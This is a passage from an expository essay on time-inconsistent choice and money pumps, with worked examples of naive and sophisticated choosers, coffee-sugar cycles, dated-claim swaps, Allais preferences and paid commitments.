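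Drouhin credits Burness with proving in 1976 that a discount function is time-consistent when it is the product of one factor that depends only on the decision date, t, and another that depends only on the reward date. The factor for t cancels out of the ratio of the weights on two rewards, so the decision date doesn't affect their ranking. This condition is the continuous-time counterpart of Lattimore and Hutter's rescaling.

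People who choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, violate stationarity. To find out whether they are also time-inconsistent, an experimenter has to ask them again after 30 days. Drouhin notes that until recently very few studies measured discounting in the same people at different dates.

### Four prizes

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin use an example about films to compare naive and sophisticated choosers. A chooser has a coupon for one film and can use it on any of the next four Saturdays, when the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in turn. The chooser gives full weight to the present and half weight to all later dates.

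On the first Saturday, the best plan is to wait for the last film, which is worth ½ × 13 = 6.5 from there. A chooser who can bind itself to this plan gets 13. Otherwise the outcome depends on what the chooser expects to happen if it waits:

| Saturday | Film now | Waiting, as the naive chooser sees it | Waiting, as the sophisticated chooser sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 |
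| 2 | 5 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | ½ × 8 = 4 |
| 3 | 8 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | – | – |

The naive chooser waits twice, each time believing it will hold out for the last film. On the third Saturday, an immediate 8 beats 6.5, so it gives in and gets 8.

The sophisticated chooser reasons backward. It knows that on the third Saturday it would take the 8 rather than wait, so on the second it would be choosing between 5 now and 8 later, and would take the 5. Waiting on the first Saturday would therefore lead only to the 5, which is worth 2.5 from that Saturday's viewpoint, so it takes the 3 at once.

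Foresight therefore makes this chooser worse off, even by the weights it uses on the first Saturday, when the naive chooser's 8 would be worth 4. The sophisticated chooser would commit to either of the last two films if it could. The naive chooser has no reason to pay for such a commitment, because it expects to carry out its plan.

Foresight helps when costs, rather than rewards, are immediate. Suppose the chooser must miss one of the four films to write a report, and the reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever it is written. The naive chooser puts the report off every week and misses the best film, worth 13. The sophisticated chooser knows that on the third Saturday it would put the report off to the fourth. On the second Saturday, a loss of 5 now counts for less than half of 13, so it would write the report then. Knowing this, it puts the report off on the first Saturday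 and misses only the film worth 5. A chooser who weighted all dates equally would miss the film worth 3.

In both examples the sophisticated chooser acts before the naive one, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in their model sophisticated choosers never act later than naive ones. They may even act sooner than someone with no bias toward the present. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a sophisticated student writes a paper on Friday night, although Saturday would be better, because on Saturday the student would put it off until Sunday.

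Even a small bias toward the present can cause a large loss. Suppose there are twenty prizes, each 5 per cent larger than the one before, and the chooser gives all later dates a weight of 0.9 relative to the present. The chooser always prefers taking a prize now to waiting one step, because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, which is less than 1. The sophisticated chooser therefore takes the first prize, although the last is about two and a half times as large. The naive chooser holds out until the eighteenth. When costs rather than rewards are immediate, a small bias can instead cause the naive chooser a large loss.

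### Choosing now and valuing what follows

The sophisticated chooser's reasoning needs two functions. Let β be the extra weight on everything after the present and δ the ordinary discount factor for each step. In the film example, β is ½ and δ is 1. The first function scores an action for the purpose of choosing now:

$$C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \beta\delta\, W(s')\,\right]$$

The chooser picks the action π(s) with the highest score. The second function gives the value of continuing from s, as the chooser's earlier selves see it:

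$$W(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \delta\, W(s')\,\right] \quad \text{when the action is } \pi(s).$$

An earlier self doesn't apply β between two dates that are both in its future, so W doesn't include β. For the coupon, W is 13 on the fourth Saturday, 8 on the third, 5 on the second and 3 on the first.

W satisfies the Bellman equation for the fixed policy π, so it correctly gives the value of following π. But it doesn't satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which takes the maximum over actions. On the third Saturday, the chooser can have 8 now or wait for 13. With δ = 1 the maximum is 13, while W is 8, so the Bellman error is 8 − 13 = −5. A better price estimate would have removed the error in the grower's notebook, but a better estimate wouldn't remove this one, because the chooser will in fact take the 8.

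The score for choosing now can't replace W either. In the report example, putting the report off on the third Saturday costs 6.5 by that day's weights. If the chooser halved this figure again on the second Saturday, waiting would seem to cost only 3.25, and the chooser would wrongly put the report off. The chooser has to halve the full cost of 13 instead.

Bellman's swap argument fails for the same reason. A change that improves the plan by the third Saturday's weights may make it worse by the first Saturday's.

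A single W is enough here because all earlier selves agree on the relative weights of the dates ahead of them. With other discount vectors, they may disagree, and the chooser then needs a separate valuation of the future for each earlier date.

Lattimore and Hutter show that sophisticated choice is not ordinary maximisation with a different discount factor, even though a chooser with geometric discounting and a factor of ½ would also take the 3. In their example, an agent can take 4 now and nothing afterwards, or take 1 now and continue. If it continues, it chooses either 3 at the second step, or 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. The first self weights the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, and the second self weights the remaining two by 3 and 1.

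The first self likes the sequence 1, 1, 3 best and values it at 9. But the second self would take 3 at once, which it values at 9, rather than continue, which it values at 6. The first self values the sequence at only 5 if the second self does this, so it takes 4 now, which it values at 8. If the second self could take only 1 at once instead of 3, it would continue to the end, so the first self would continue too.

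In both versions the agent passes over the option we changed, yet the change makes it switch from "4 now" to "1, 1, 3". An agent that maximised one fixed weighted sum would rank those two the same way in both versions. If a coin flip determines which version the agent faces, no single discount vector can explain its policy.

### Postponing forever

The naive chooser in the film example got 8, but Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gets nothing. It can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward is ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third, and so on. The agent gives full weight to rewards at the current and next steps and ignores all later ones.

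At the first step, the agent compares ½ now with ⅔ at the next step and decides to wait. At the second step, it compares ⅔ with ¾ and waits again. The next reward is always slightly larger, so the agent postpones forever. An agent with geometric discounting and a factor of 0.9 would collect ¾ at the third step, because the discounted value of that reward, 0.81 × ¾ ≈ 0.61, is higher than that of stopping at any other step.

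Programs that play games such as chess often look a fixed number of moves ahead, so they have the same kind of moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious problems because few games have rewards like these. They also prove that an agent whose discounting is nearly consistent can lose only a little.

A sophisticated agent with the same two-step horizon does collect a reward, but the timing can follow either of two patterns. The agent should wait if it expects to collect at the next step, and collect now if it expects to wait then, since anything later is beyond its horizon. Collecting at every odd step and collecting at every even step are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no self gains by being the only one to depart from the pattern. The odd pattern yields ½ at once and the even pattern yields ⅔ one step later, so the first self would prefer the even one.

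The film example had only one solution because it had a last Saturday to reason backward from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists in the endless problems they study, but say that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to how an agent should choose among several equilibria. They take this as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

### Plans that every self would give up

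*Who Are I* points out that there is no uniform criterion for comparing Strotz's types, so it is hard to say which does best. In the film example, the first self would rather wait for the 13 than take the 3, but the third self would rather take its 8 than wait, so the selves disagree about which policy is better.

Zhang (2023), in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, avoids this difficulty by constructing cases in which all the selves agree. In the first, time runs continuously from 0 to 1, and at each moment the agent sets a dial $\alpha$ anywhere between −1 and 1. The self at time t wants to minimise the cost

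$$J(t) = \int_t^1 c(s)\,\alpha_s \left(\int_s^1 \alpha_r\,dr\right) ds.$$

The inner integral is the total of all future dial settings. The price c is always positive and alternates between 1 and 6 over shorter and shorter stretches.

The present self lowers its cost by setting the dial to −1 if the total still to come is positive, and to +1 if it is negative. The total is zero at the end, and as we work backward from there, it can become positive only through positive settings, which no self would choose. The same is true in reverse for a negative total. The only equilibrium is therefore to leave the dial at 0 throughout, and its cost is zero.

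Now suppose the agent sets the dial to +1 whenever the price is 1 and to −1 whenever it is 6. The stretches at the lower price are three times as long, so the remaining total stays positive until the end. The agent pays at the low price for its positive settings and gains at the high price from its negative ones. Its cost is −1/32 at time 0 and stays below zero until the end. Every self except the last would do better under this plan, and the last would do no worse.

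A similar outcome occurs in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who don't trust each other both end up worse off. Zhang argues that an agent has no such reason to distrust its own future selves, so it would not be wise to follow the equilibrium here. He doesn't claim that the alternative plan is the best one. An agent that wanted to follow that plan would also need a way to keep its later selves from departing from it, as a resolute chooser tries to do.

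In Zhang's second example, the agent at each moment t wants its activity at every later time s to be 2(s − t), so that it starts at zero and rises steadily. It tries to minimise the total gap between this ideal and what it actually does. It resembles someone who always plans to begin exercising gently and build up. The naive agent is always at the start of a new plan, so it does nothing, and the total gap from time t onward is the square of the time remaining. If its activity always equalled the time remaining, starting high and tapering off, the total gap would be five sixths as large from every starting point.

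In these examples, every self before the end can gain only because time is continuous. In a problem with separate steps, the last self always does what is best for itself, so no alternative can make it better off. Zhang notes that all the earlier selves could still gain.

### Who saves more?

It may seem that someone who foresees their own overspending would save more than someone who doesn't. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, found that the answer does not depend on the discounting at all. Their agents spread a fixed amount of wealth over a finite life, and get utility from consumption c in each period according to

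$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta}.$$

An agent with a larger θ dislikes uneven consumption more. When θ is 1, utility is the logarithm of c. The sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive one if and only if θ is at least 1. Pollak had already shown in 1968 that the two save the same with logarithmic utility.

With three periods, no interest, and a weight of ½ on all later periods, the shares of wealth that the agents spend in the first period are:

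| θ | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 41.1% |

The sophisticated agent knows that its second-period self will spend too much of whatever it inherits. This makes saving less attractive, because part of the money will be spent badly, but also more urgent, because the third period will be short of money. Groneck and colleagues warn that this common explanation is incomplete, since the bias also changes how much the naive agent spends. Their proof compares the two agents directly.

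The result still holds if the agents' investment returns are uncertain. It can fail if they have risky incomes or can't borrow. In those cases the share of its wealth that a later self spends depends on how much it inherits, so a sophisticated agent can influence its later self by saving more or less, while a naive agent sees no need to.

### Rebuilding a range of probabilities

Plans can also change without unusual discounting if the agent is unsure of the probabilities. *The Price of Relearning* (Yan, August 2026) studies agents that, like the farmer with two crops, have a range of plausible probabilities and judge each option by its worst case. As data arrive, such an agent can update every probability in its old range by Bayes' rule or build a new range around its latest estimate.

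Suppose the agent thinks the chance of high demand is between 0.3 and 0.7. It then sees a signal that appears with probability 0.8 if demand is high and 0.2 if it is low. Bayes' rule updates the range to roughly 0.63 to 0.90. The agent can now take 0.3 for certain or make a bet that pays 1 if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low. Under the updated range, the bet is worth only 0.26 in the worst case, so the earlier self plans to take the sure 0.3. If the later self instead forms a new range of 0.7 to 0.9, the bet is worth 0.4 in the worst case, so the later self takes the bet.

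Yan compares three ways of choosing in such problems. An agent can commit at the start to the plan with the best worst case. It can use backward induction with its original range, letting the worst case differ between steps. Or it can be sophisticated and choose knowing that its later selves will rebuild the range. Yan's version of sophisticated choice again separates choosing from valuing, since each self chooses by its own new range while earlier selves value the result by theirs.

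In a finite decision tree, all three methods agree for every set of rewards exactly when two conditions hold. First, allowing the worst case to vary from step to step must not change the worst-case value of any payoff. Second, the new range must give every payoff the same worst-case value as the old range after updating. Neither condition implies the other. The bet on demand violates the second, because the two ranges give it different values. Even if a condition fails, the three methods may agree in a particular problem, for instance if one option is far better than the rest.

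The second condition is hard to reconcile with learning. Bayes' rule moves both ends of a range by the same distance in log-odds, so the updated range in the example is still 1.69 wide. The rebuilt range is only 1.35 wide. Yan proves that if the evidence can be arbitrarily weak and point in any direction, a rule that always meets the condition can never narrow the range to the truth unless the agent started with a single probability.

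## Can a chooser who does not look ahead be drained by trades?

Alex lost $3 on computers by treating each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson calls this myopic choice and distinguishes it from naive choice. A naive chooser, like the one with the film coupon, compares whole plans but doesn't ask whether it will carry out the one it picks. Comparing whole plans isn't enough to prevent such losses. A naive chooser can see that paying to get back what it started with is a bad plan and still end up doing so without ever planning to.

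### Three offers of coffee

Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. The drinker can tell one lump from three and prefers three. The preferences therefore form a cycle. The drinker has a cup with one lump, and a trader makes up to three offers, stopping if the drinker refuses one:

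1. swap the cup with one lump for a cup with three
2. swap the cup with three lumps for a cup with two
3. swap the cup with two lumps for a cup with one, and pay a small fee.

A myopic drinker accepts all three offers because each time they prefer what they would get to what they would give up. They end up with the cup they started with, and have paid to get it back.

A naive drinker compares four possible outcomes: one lump for free, three lumps, two lumps, and one lump with the fee. None is best, because for each one there is another that the drinker prefers. Gustafsson therefore uses a weaker rule, which excludes an outcome only if the drinker prefers some other outcome both to it and to everything the drinker likes less than it. This rule excludes one lump with the fee, because the drinker prefers one lump for free both to that and to two lumps. The other three outcomes are acceptable.

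The drinker may therefore set out to get two lumps, intending to refuse the last offer. By the time that offer comes, one lump for free is no longer available, so the drinker has to choose between two lumps and one lump with the fee, and pays the fee. The rule doesn't force this result, since the drinker could also have decided to keep the first cup.

A drinker who predicts its own choices avoids the fee. It knows that it would accept the last offer, so swapping three lumps for two would really lead to one lump with the fee, which it likes less than three lumps. It accepts the first offer, refuses the next, and ends up with three lumps at no cost. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes foresight as a combination of foreknowledge and prudence. The naive drinker may know every offer in advance and still lack prudence. (Other pumps work even against foresight.)

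### A swap and a swap back

The coffee drinker's preferences stay the same throughout. If a chooser's preferences change as time passes, a trader may need only two offers.

Suppose a chooser gives full weight to money it receives or pays today and half weight to all later money. It owns a claim to $100 due on day 30. On day 0, a trader offers to swap this claim for one to $110 due on day 31, and charges a $1 fee. On day 30, the trader offers to swap the $110 claim for $100 at once, again for a $1 fee.

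On day 0, the $100 claim is worth 50 to the chooser and the $110 claim is worth 55, or 54 after the fee, so it accepts the trade. On day 30, the $110 is still a day away and worth 55, while $100 now is worth 100, or 99 after the fee, so it accepts again. It now has the $100 it would have received that day anyway, but has paid $2 in fees.

A myopic chooser accepts because each swap looks good by itself. A naive chooser accepts even if the trader announces both offers on day 0. The table shows what it would receive or pay under each plan, in dollars:

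| Plan | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 31 | Value to the chooser on day 0 | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to swap | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Swap and keep the $110 claim | −1 | 0 | 110 | 54 | −9 |
| Swap and swap back | −1 | 99 | 0 | 48.5 | 2 |

The naive chooser likes the plan worth 54 best, so it makes the first swap and intends to refuse the second. Unlike the coffee drinker, it has a single best plan, and that plan starts with the trade that exposes the chooser to the loss.

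The trader never needs $110. On day 0 it takes over the $100 claim and gives the chooser its own promise to pay $110. On day 30 it collects the $100, hands it to the chooser and gets its promise back, a day before payment is due. The trader then owes nothing more and keeps the two fees.

The trader could charge much more. The chooser would pay anything up to $5 for the day-0 swap and up to $45 for the day-30 swap, so the trader could take almost $50. If the later claim paid X dollars instead, the limits would be X/2 − 50 and 100 − X/2, which add up to 50 whatever X is. The trader can take almost a fraction 1 − β of the original claim from a chooser who gives later money a weight of β. With a weight of 0.9, that is nearly $10 out of $100.

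Alex's trader could start again with the same three computers, but this trader can't reuse the original claim, because it has paid out by the end of day 30. The trader can't swap the claims back and forth before then, because the chooser prefers the later claim until day 30. To repeat the sequence, the trader needs new dated claims. If the chooser has a pension that pays $100 every 30 days, the trader can offer on day 30 to swap the day-60 payment for $110 on day 61, reverse that swap on day 60, and do the same with each later payment. The trader makes $2 from every payment, so it can drain the chooser for as long as the pension lasts, but no faster than the payments fall due.

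*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives a similar example with consumption over three days. The agent again halves the weight of later days, but its utility is logarithmic, so extra consumption on a day matters less the more it already has that day. It starts with 3, 2 and 1 units for the three days. A trader offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead. The agent finds this just as good, despite the smaller total, because on day 1 it prefers equal consumption on the two later days. On day 2 it wants to consume more that day, so it trades the remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. It ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less on every day than it started with. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences would keep its 3, 2 and 1.

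Naive and sophisticated consumers might be hard to tell apart by their purchases, since with logarithmic utility both save the same amounts. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, show that, at fixed prices, a single set of unchanging preferences could explain what both buy. They note that carefully chosen trades can still impoverish a consumer whose behaviour looks consistent in this way.

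### What the trader needs

The trades work only if the later claim is the right size. If it paid less than $100, the chooser wouldn't want it on day 0, and if it paid more than $200, the chooser would keep it on day 30. Fees of $1 narrow the range to between $102 and $198. A weaker bias also narrows the range. If the chooser gives later money a weight of 0.9, the later claim must pay between $100 and about $111 before fees. The chooser must also have nowhere better to trade, because competition can remove the trader's profit, as *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) shows.

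The trader must also know that the chooser's preference will reverse. If the chooser keeps the $110 claim, the trader loses $9. With $1 fees, the trader must therefore predict the reversal correctly more than nine times out of eleven to make money on average.

This makes the example doubtful under Gustafsson's own standard that an exploiter may not rely on knowledge unavailable to the agent. The naive chooser knows both offers, but the trader is better at predicting what the chooser will do on day 30. Arguably, the chooser could have worked this out from its own weights. Gustafsson also mentions the philosopher Briggs's suggestion that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects, which this trader does.

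The pump works only if the chooser's preferences reverse and it wrongly predicts its own later choice. A chooser with the same preferences who foresees the day-30 swap refuses the day-0 swap, because accepting would lead to the plan in the last row of the table, which is worth 48.5, while refusing gives it 50. It would refuse even if the day-0 swap were free, because accepting would then be worth only ½ × 99 = 49.5.

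Finally, the trader needs a chooser who doesn't learn. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* shows that, in problems about when to do a pleasant or unpleasant task, a naive agent who keeps revising its strategy in response to its own behaviour becomes sophisticated after a finite number of steps. In the example with dated claims, a single correct revision is enough, because a chooser who remembers swapping back last month and expects to do so again refuses the next offer.

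O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that naive people may learn about their own tendencies, but doubt that learning is so simple. People may know that they are too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one.

Learning matters in a different way for the coffee drinker. Some critics of money-pump arguments object that an agent may revise its preferences. Gustafsson replies that if the agent must give up its cyclic preferences to escape, the argument has succeeded. The chooser with dated claims can escape by correcting its prediction, without changing its preferences.

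The forum post *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?* asks why a bias that is supposed to be so common leads to so little money-pumping. It considers the obvious candidates, such as the dieting and gambling industries, fairly small, and suggests that the bias may not be so bad in practice. Another possible explanation is that people are strongly biased but rarely meet a trader who has suitable claims and can predict their reversals. Even in theory, behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps, as *On Money Pumps* (2001) shows.

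### Losing money and disappointing an earlier self

The chooser who swaps twice has $1 less on day 0 and $1 less on day 30 than if it had refused, and the same amount on day 31. The loss is sure because refusing is better whatever positive weights the chooser gives to the three dates. Someone who borrows 60 cents today and repays $1 in a month also ends up with less money in total, but has more today, so a sufficiently impatient person may reasonably want the loan.

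A broken plan doesn't usually involve a sure loss. Suppose the chooser already owned the $110 claim and could exchange it on day 30 for $100 in cash, without a fee. On day 0 it plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 it takes the cash. By its day-0 weights, the cash is worth 50 and the claim 55; by its day-30 weights, the cash is worth 100 and the claim still 55. The chooser gave up $10 to have money one day sooner, and whether this was a mistake depends on which day's weights we use. In the pump, the chooser first makes a trade in the opposite direction. The two trades cancel out, so it pays the fees without getting its money any sooner.

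When no one arranges trades to exploit them, inconsistent people needn't earn less than consistent ones. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, gave 881 people 40 choices between payments at different times and 32 choices involving risk. Most people were time-inconsistent, and the inconsistent subjects earned more. This can happen because a consistent person who always takes $100 sooner over $110 later gets $200 from two such choices, while an inconsistent person who waits once gets $210.

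Procrastination can be worse than a single broken plan. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) discusses someone who should send a package right away but puts it off until the end of the period. Suppose, for example, that sending it costs 10 in effort on the day, and each day of delay adds 2 to the later costs. If the sender halves all later costs, sending it today costs 10 and sending it tomorrow seems to cost only ½ × 12 = 6. The comparison is the same every day. If the package finally goes out on day 30, the total cost is 70, or 35 by the day-0 weights. The day-0 self would rather have sent the package on day 0, and all the later selves would also prefer it to be gone already. But this isn't a sure loss, because the sender avoided the effort on day 0.

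O'Donoghue and Rabin judge such outcomes from what they call the long-run perspective, which weights all dates equally. They show that a small bias can cause large losses by this standard, and nobody else need gain from those losses.

They also show, however, that procrastination can occasionally cause a sure loss without any trader. In their example, a person must do a task exactly once, in one of three periods. Doing it in the first period costs nothing and brings a later reward of 1. Doing it in the second costs 5 and brings a later reward of 8, and doing it in the third costs 1 and brings nothing. The person halves the value of everything that comes later. In the first period, doing the task is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5, but doing it in the second seems to be worth ½ × (8 − 5) = 1.5, so the person waits. In the second period, the cost is immediate, so doing the task is worth ½ × 8 − 5 = −1, while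 waiting is worth ½ × (−1) = −0.5, and the person waits again. The person ends up with a cost of 1 and no reward, although doing the task in the first period would have brought a reward of 1 at no cost.

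## Does looking ahead prevent exploitation?

The coffee drinker who predicted the last swap made one trade, stopped, and got three lumps at no cost. Many philosophers came to think that foresight would always protect people with circular preferences. Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that money pumps work only against short-sighted choosers. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz admitted he had once argued the same, then described a pump that foresight can't stop.

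### A trader who comes back

Rabinowicz's trader offers the same swaps as before: one lump for three, three for two, and two for one with a fee. But if the drinker refuses an offer, the trader repeats it, until he has made three offers in all. (Rabinowicz charges for every swap, but a single fee at the end is enough.)

The drinker will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because nothing comes after it. At the offer before that, a drinker with three lumps will end up paying for one lump if they swap for two, and will end up with two if they refuse. They prefer one lump with the fee to two lumps, so they swap. A drinker who still has one lump because they refused at the start will get three lumps and then two if they swap, but only three if they refuse. They prefer two to three, so they also swap.

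At the start, then, accepting leads to one lump with the fee and refusing leads to two lumps. The drinker accepts, makes all three swaps, and pays for the cup they already had. The trader keeps making offers after a refusal, so refusing would only leave the drinker one swap short at the end. Rabinowicz proves that the pump works for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the fees are too small to reverse the drinker's preferences.

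A well-known objection is that this reasoning depends on what the drinker would do after refusing the first swap, which a rational drinker supposedly never does. Someone who has just chosen irrationally may have reason to doubt their next choice too.

Gustafsson shows how such doubts can block the pump. Suppose the drinker expects that after accepting the first swap they would foolishly turn down the rest and end up with three lumps, but that after refusing it they would choose well and get two. They prefer two lumps to three, so they should refuse. They therefore expect to choose foolishly only after making an irrational move, and it seems too much to require people to trust that they would choose rationally after such a move.

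### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoided this objection in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* with what they call the Upfront Money Pump. The drinker again starts with one lump, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

| Offer | If the drinker accepts | If the drinker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one lump, minus a fee | offer 2 |
| 2 | two lumps | offer 3 |
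| 3 | three lumps | one lump for free |

At offer 3, the drinker prefers three lumps to one and would accept. Refusing offer 2 would therefore lead to three lumps, so the drinker would take two. Refusing offer 1 would then lead to two lumps, and the drinker prefers one lump with the fee. They pay the fee at once to keep the cup they started with, which they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

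A myopic drinker would do better in this tree, where only the drinker who looks ahead loses money. The myopic drinker refuses Offer 1 because, taken by itself, accepting it means giving money away. They also refuse two lumps, because they prefer one, and then accept three lumps at no cost.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore need only a weaker assumption about trust, which is that a drinker who has made no irrational choices so far will choose rationally and will expect to keep doing so as long as they make none.

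They argue by contradiction. Suppose the drinker could reach offer 3 without having chosen irrationally. The drinker would take three lumps there and would have known this at offer 2, so refusing two lumps was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. A drinker who reaches offer 2 rationally therefore takes the two lumps. Now suppose the drinker could reach offer 2 rationally. At offer 1, the drinker would have known that refusing led to two lumps, which they like less than one lump with the fee, so refusing was again irrational. The argument doesn't assume that drinkers trust themselves after a mistake.

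The fee can be large. Suppose the drinker would pay one cent more for a cup they prefer, however much the two cups cost. The trader can then announce a long list of offers that goes round the cycle, each a cent cheaper than the one before. The last offer is three lumps for one cent, preceded by two lumps for two cents and one lump for three cents. The first is one lump for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning, the drinker accepts the first offer, and the trader never has to make the other hundred million.

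The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested in 2017 that a drinker might resist by following an extra rule of avoiding, where possible, any option that may lead to an outcome they wouldn't pick from the full list of outcomes. One lump with the fee is such an outcome, so a drinker who follows the rule would refuse it. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction applies to this drinker too, and constructs another pump against which the rule doesn't protect them.

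In that pump, the drinker holds a ticket that will give them one, two or three lumps with equal probability. After the draw, the trader will offer to swap the drinker's cup for one they like better, at double the usual fee. The drinker would accept whether the offer was to swap one lump for three, two for one, or three for two. But the swaps leave each cup as likely as before, so their only effect would be that the drinker pays the double fee. When the trader offers in advance to cancel the swaps for a single fee, the drinker pays it. The drinker would pick neither the ticket with the single fee nor the ticket with the double fee from the full list, so the rule can't exclude just one of them.

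### A ticket for $4,000

Preferences don't have to be circular for this kind of trade to work. Suppose an agent prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first with each probability divided by four, so the agent violates independence. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, and Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, describe it as well attested.

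Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays $4,000 if two draws both succeed. The first succeeds with probability 25 per cent and the second with probability 80 per cent. A trader announces that if the first draw succeeds, he will offer $3,000 in cash for the ticket. The agent can also pay him $10 now to cancel that future offer.

After a successful first draw, the agent would choose $3,000 for sure over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Refusing to pay the $10 therefore gives it a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The agent prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, even after the fee, so it pays.

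How much it would pay depends on how strong its preferences are. For example, it might value a gamble by multiplying the prize by 0.70 when the chance is 80 per cent, by 0.30 when it is 25 per cent, and by 0.26 when it is 20 per cent. It then values the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 at $2,800, less than the sure $3,000. But it values the ticket at $1,040 and the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 at $900. If it subtracts any fee from these values, it would pay up to $140 to stop the trader from making his later offer.

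The table shows what the agent ends up with, in dollars:

| First draw | Second draw | Probability | Refuse both offers | Refuse to pay, then take the cash | Pay the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | – | 75% | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| succeeds | fails | 5% | 0 | 3,000 | −10 |
| succeeds | succeeds | 20% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,990 |

The same draws decide the prize whether or not the agent pays, so paying leaves it exactly $10 worse off in every state than refusing both offers, which is a sure loss. But if the agent hadn't paid, it would actually have taken the cash. Paying isn't a sure loss compared with that, because it brings $990 more if both draws succeed.

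An agent that didn't look ahead would refuse to pay $10 for a ticket it already had, and would later take the cash, abandoning a gamble it had preferred. But nobody would collect a fee. The pump also works only if the agent's choice changes after the first draw. Cubitt and colleagues tested several principles of dynamic choice using real money, and found that people violated "timing independence", which roughly requires them to choose the same way whether they decide before the first draw or after it.

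The most famous violation of independence, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, needs a different decision tree. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, credits Howard Raiffa with showing in 1968 that someone with these preferences will be dynamically inconsistent if the problem comes in two stages.

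Gustafsson uses a fair coin to turn the Allais preferences into a money pump. The agent starts with a ticket that gives the 11 per cent chance of $1 million after heads, and the lottery with the 1 per cent risk of nothing after tails. After the toss, the trader will offer to swap the first for the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, or the second for the sure $1 million, for a double fee. The agent would accept either swap because it prefers what the trader offers. Before the toss, however, the chances are the same with or without the swaps: 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing. The agent foresees paying a double fee for no improvement, so it pays a single fee to prevent the swaps.

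This argument assumes that an agent prefers a smaller fee when the chances are the same. Gustafsson notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts an even stronger principle.

### Selling a commitment

The agent that subtracts twice the variance plans to take 10 if the coin lands heads, but will then want 12. Suppose a trader offers, before the toss, to bind it to taking 10 for a fee of 0.5. Refusing scores 9, because the agent expects to take 12 after heads. Paying scores 9.5, because the agent then gets 9.5 for certain. The agent therefore pays, and would have paid any fee up to 1.

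The agent ends up with 9.5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If it had refused to pay, it would have had 10 after tails and either 10 or 12 after heads, so it would have been better off in both states even if it had made the switch it was paying to prevent. The ticket holder who paid the $10 fee, by contrast, avoided a possibly worse outcome.

Part of the problem is the score itself, which ranks a sure 9.5 above a coin toss between 10 and 12. A trader could therefore sell the agent that exchange in a single trade. The agent with the $4,000 ticket has no such preference in any single comparison, so it is a better test of whether violating independence is costly in itself.

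The sophisticated chooser with the film coupon, who otherwise settles for the film worth 3, would also pay for a commitment to wait for the last one. Suppose the commitment costs the equivalent of 2 units of enjoyment on the first Saturday. Paying is then worth 6.5 − 2 = 4.5, which is more than 3, so the chooser buys the commitment. The chooser's present self prefers to give up 5 units this week, counting the fee and the missed film, in order to get 13 in the last week.

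People do seem to value commitments outside examples like these. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2021) studied brokerage records and ran two preregistered experiments. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but then did the opposite. More of them accepted a risk when the researchers offered to commit them to their initial plan.

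### Is the fee exploitation?

Anyone who could wait would have seen the last film without paying the 2, so the film chooser, like the coffee drinker, seems to have paid for something available for free.

On Gustafsson's definition of exploitation, however, the seller of the commitment has not exploited the film chooser. The definition requires that the agent knowingly end up with a worse version of what it would have had by refusing all the trader's offers, and that only one available plan count as refusing them. If the film chooser turns down the commitment, it still has four plans, one for each Saturday, and three of them lead to other films.

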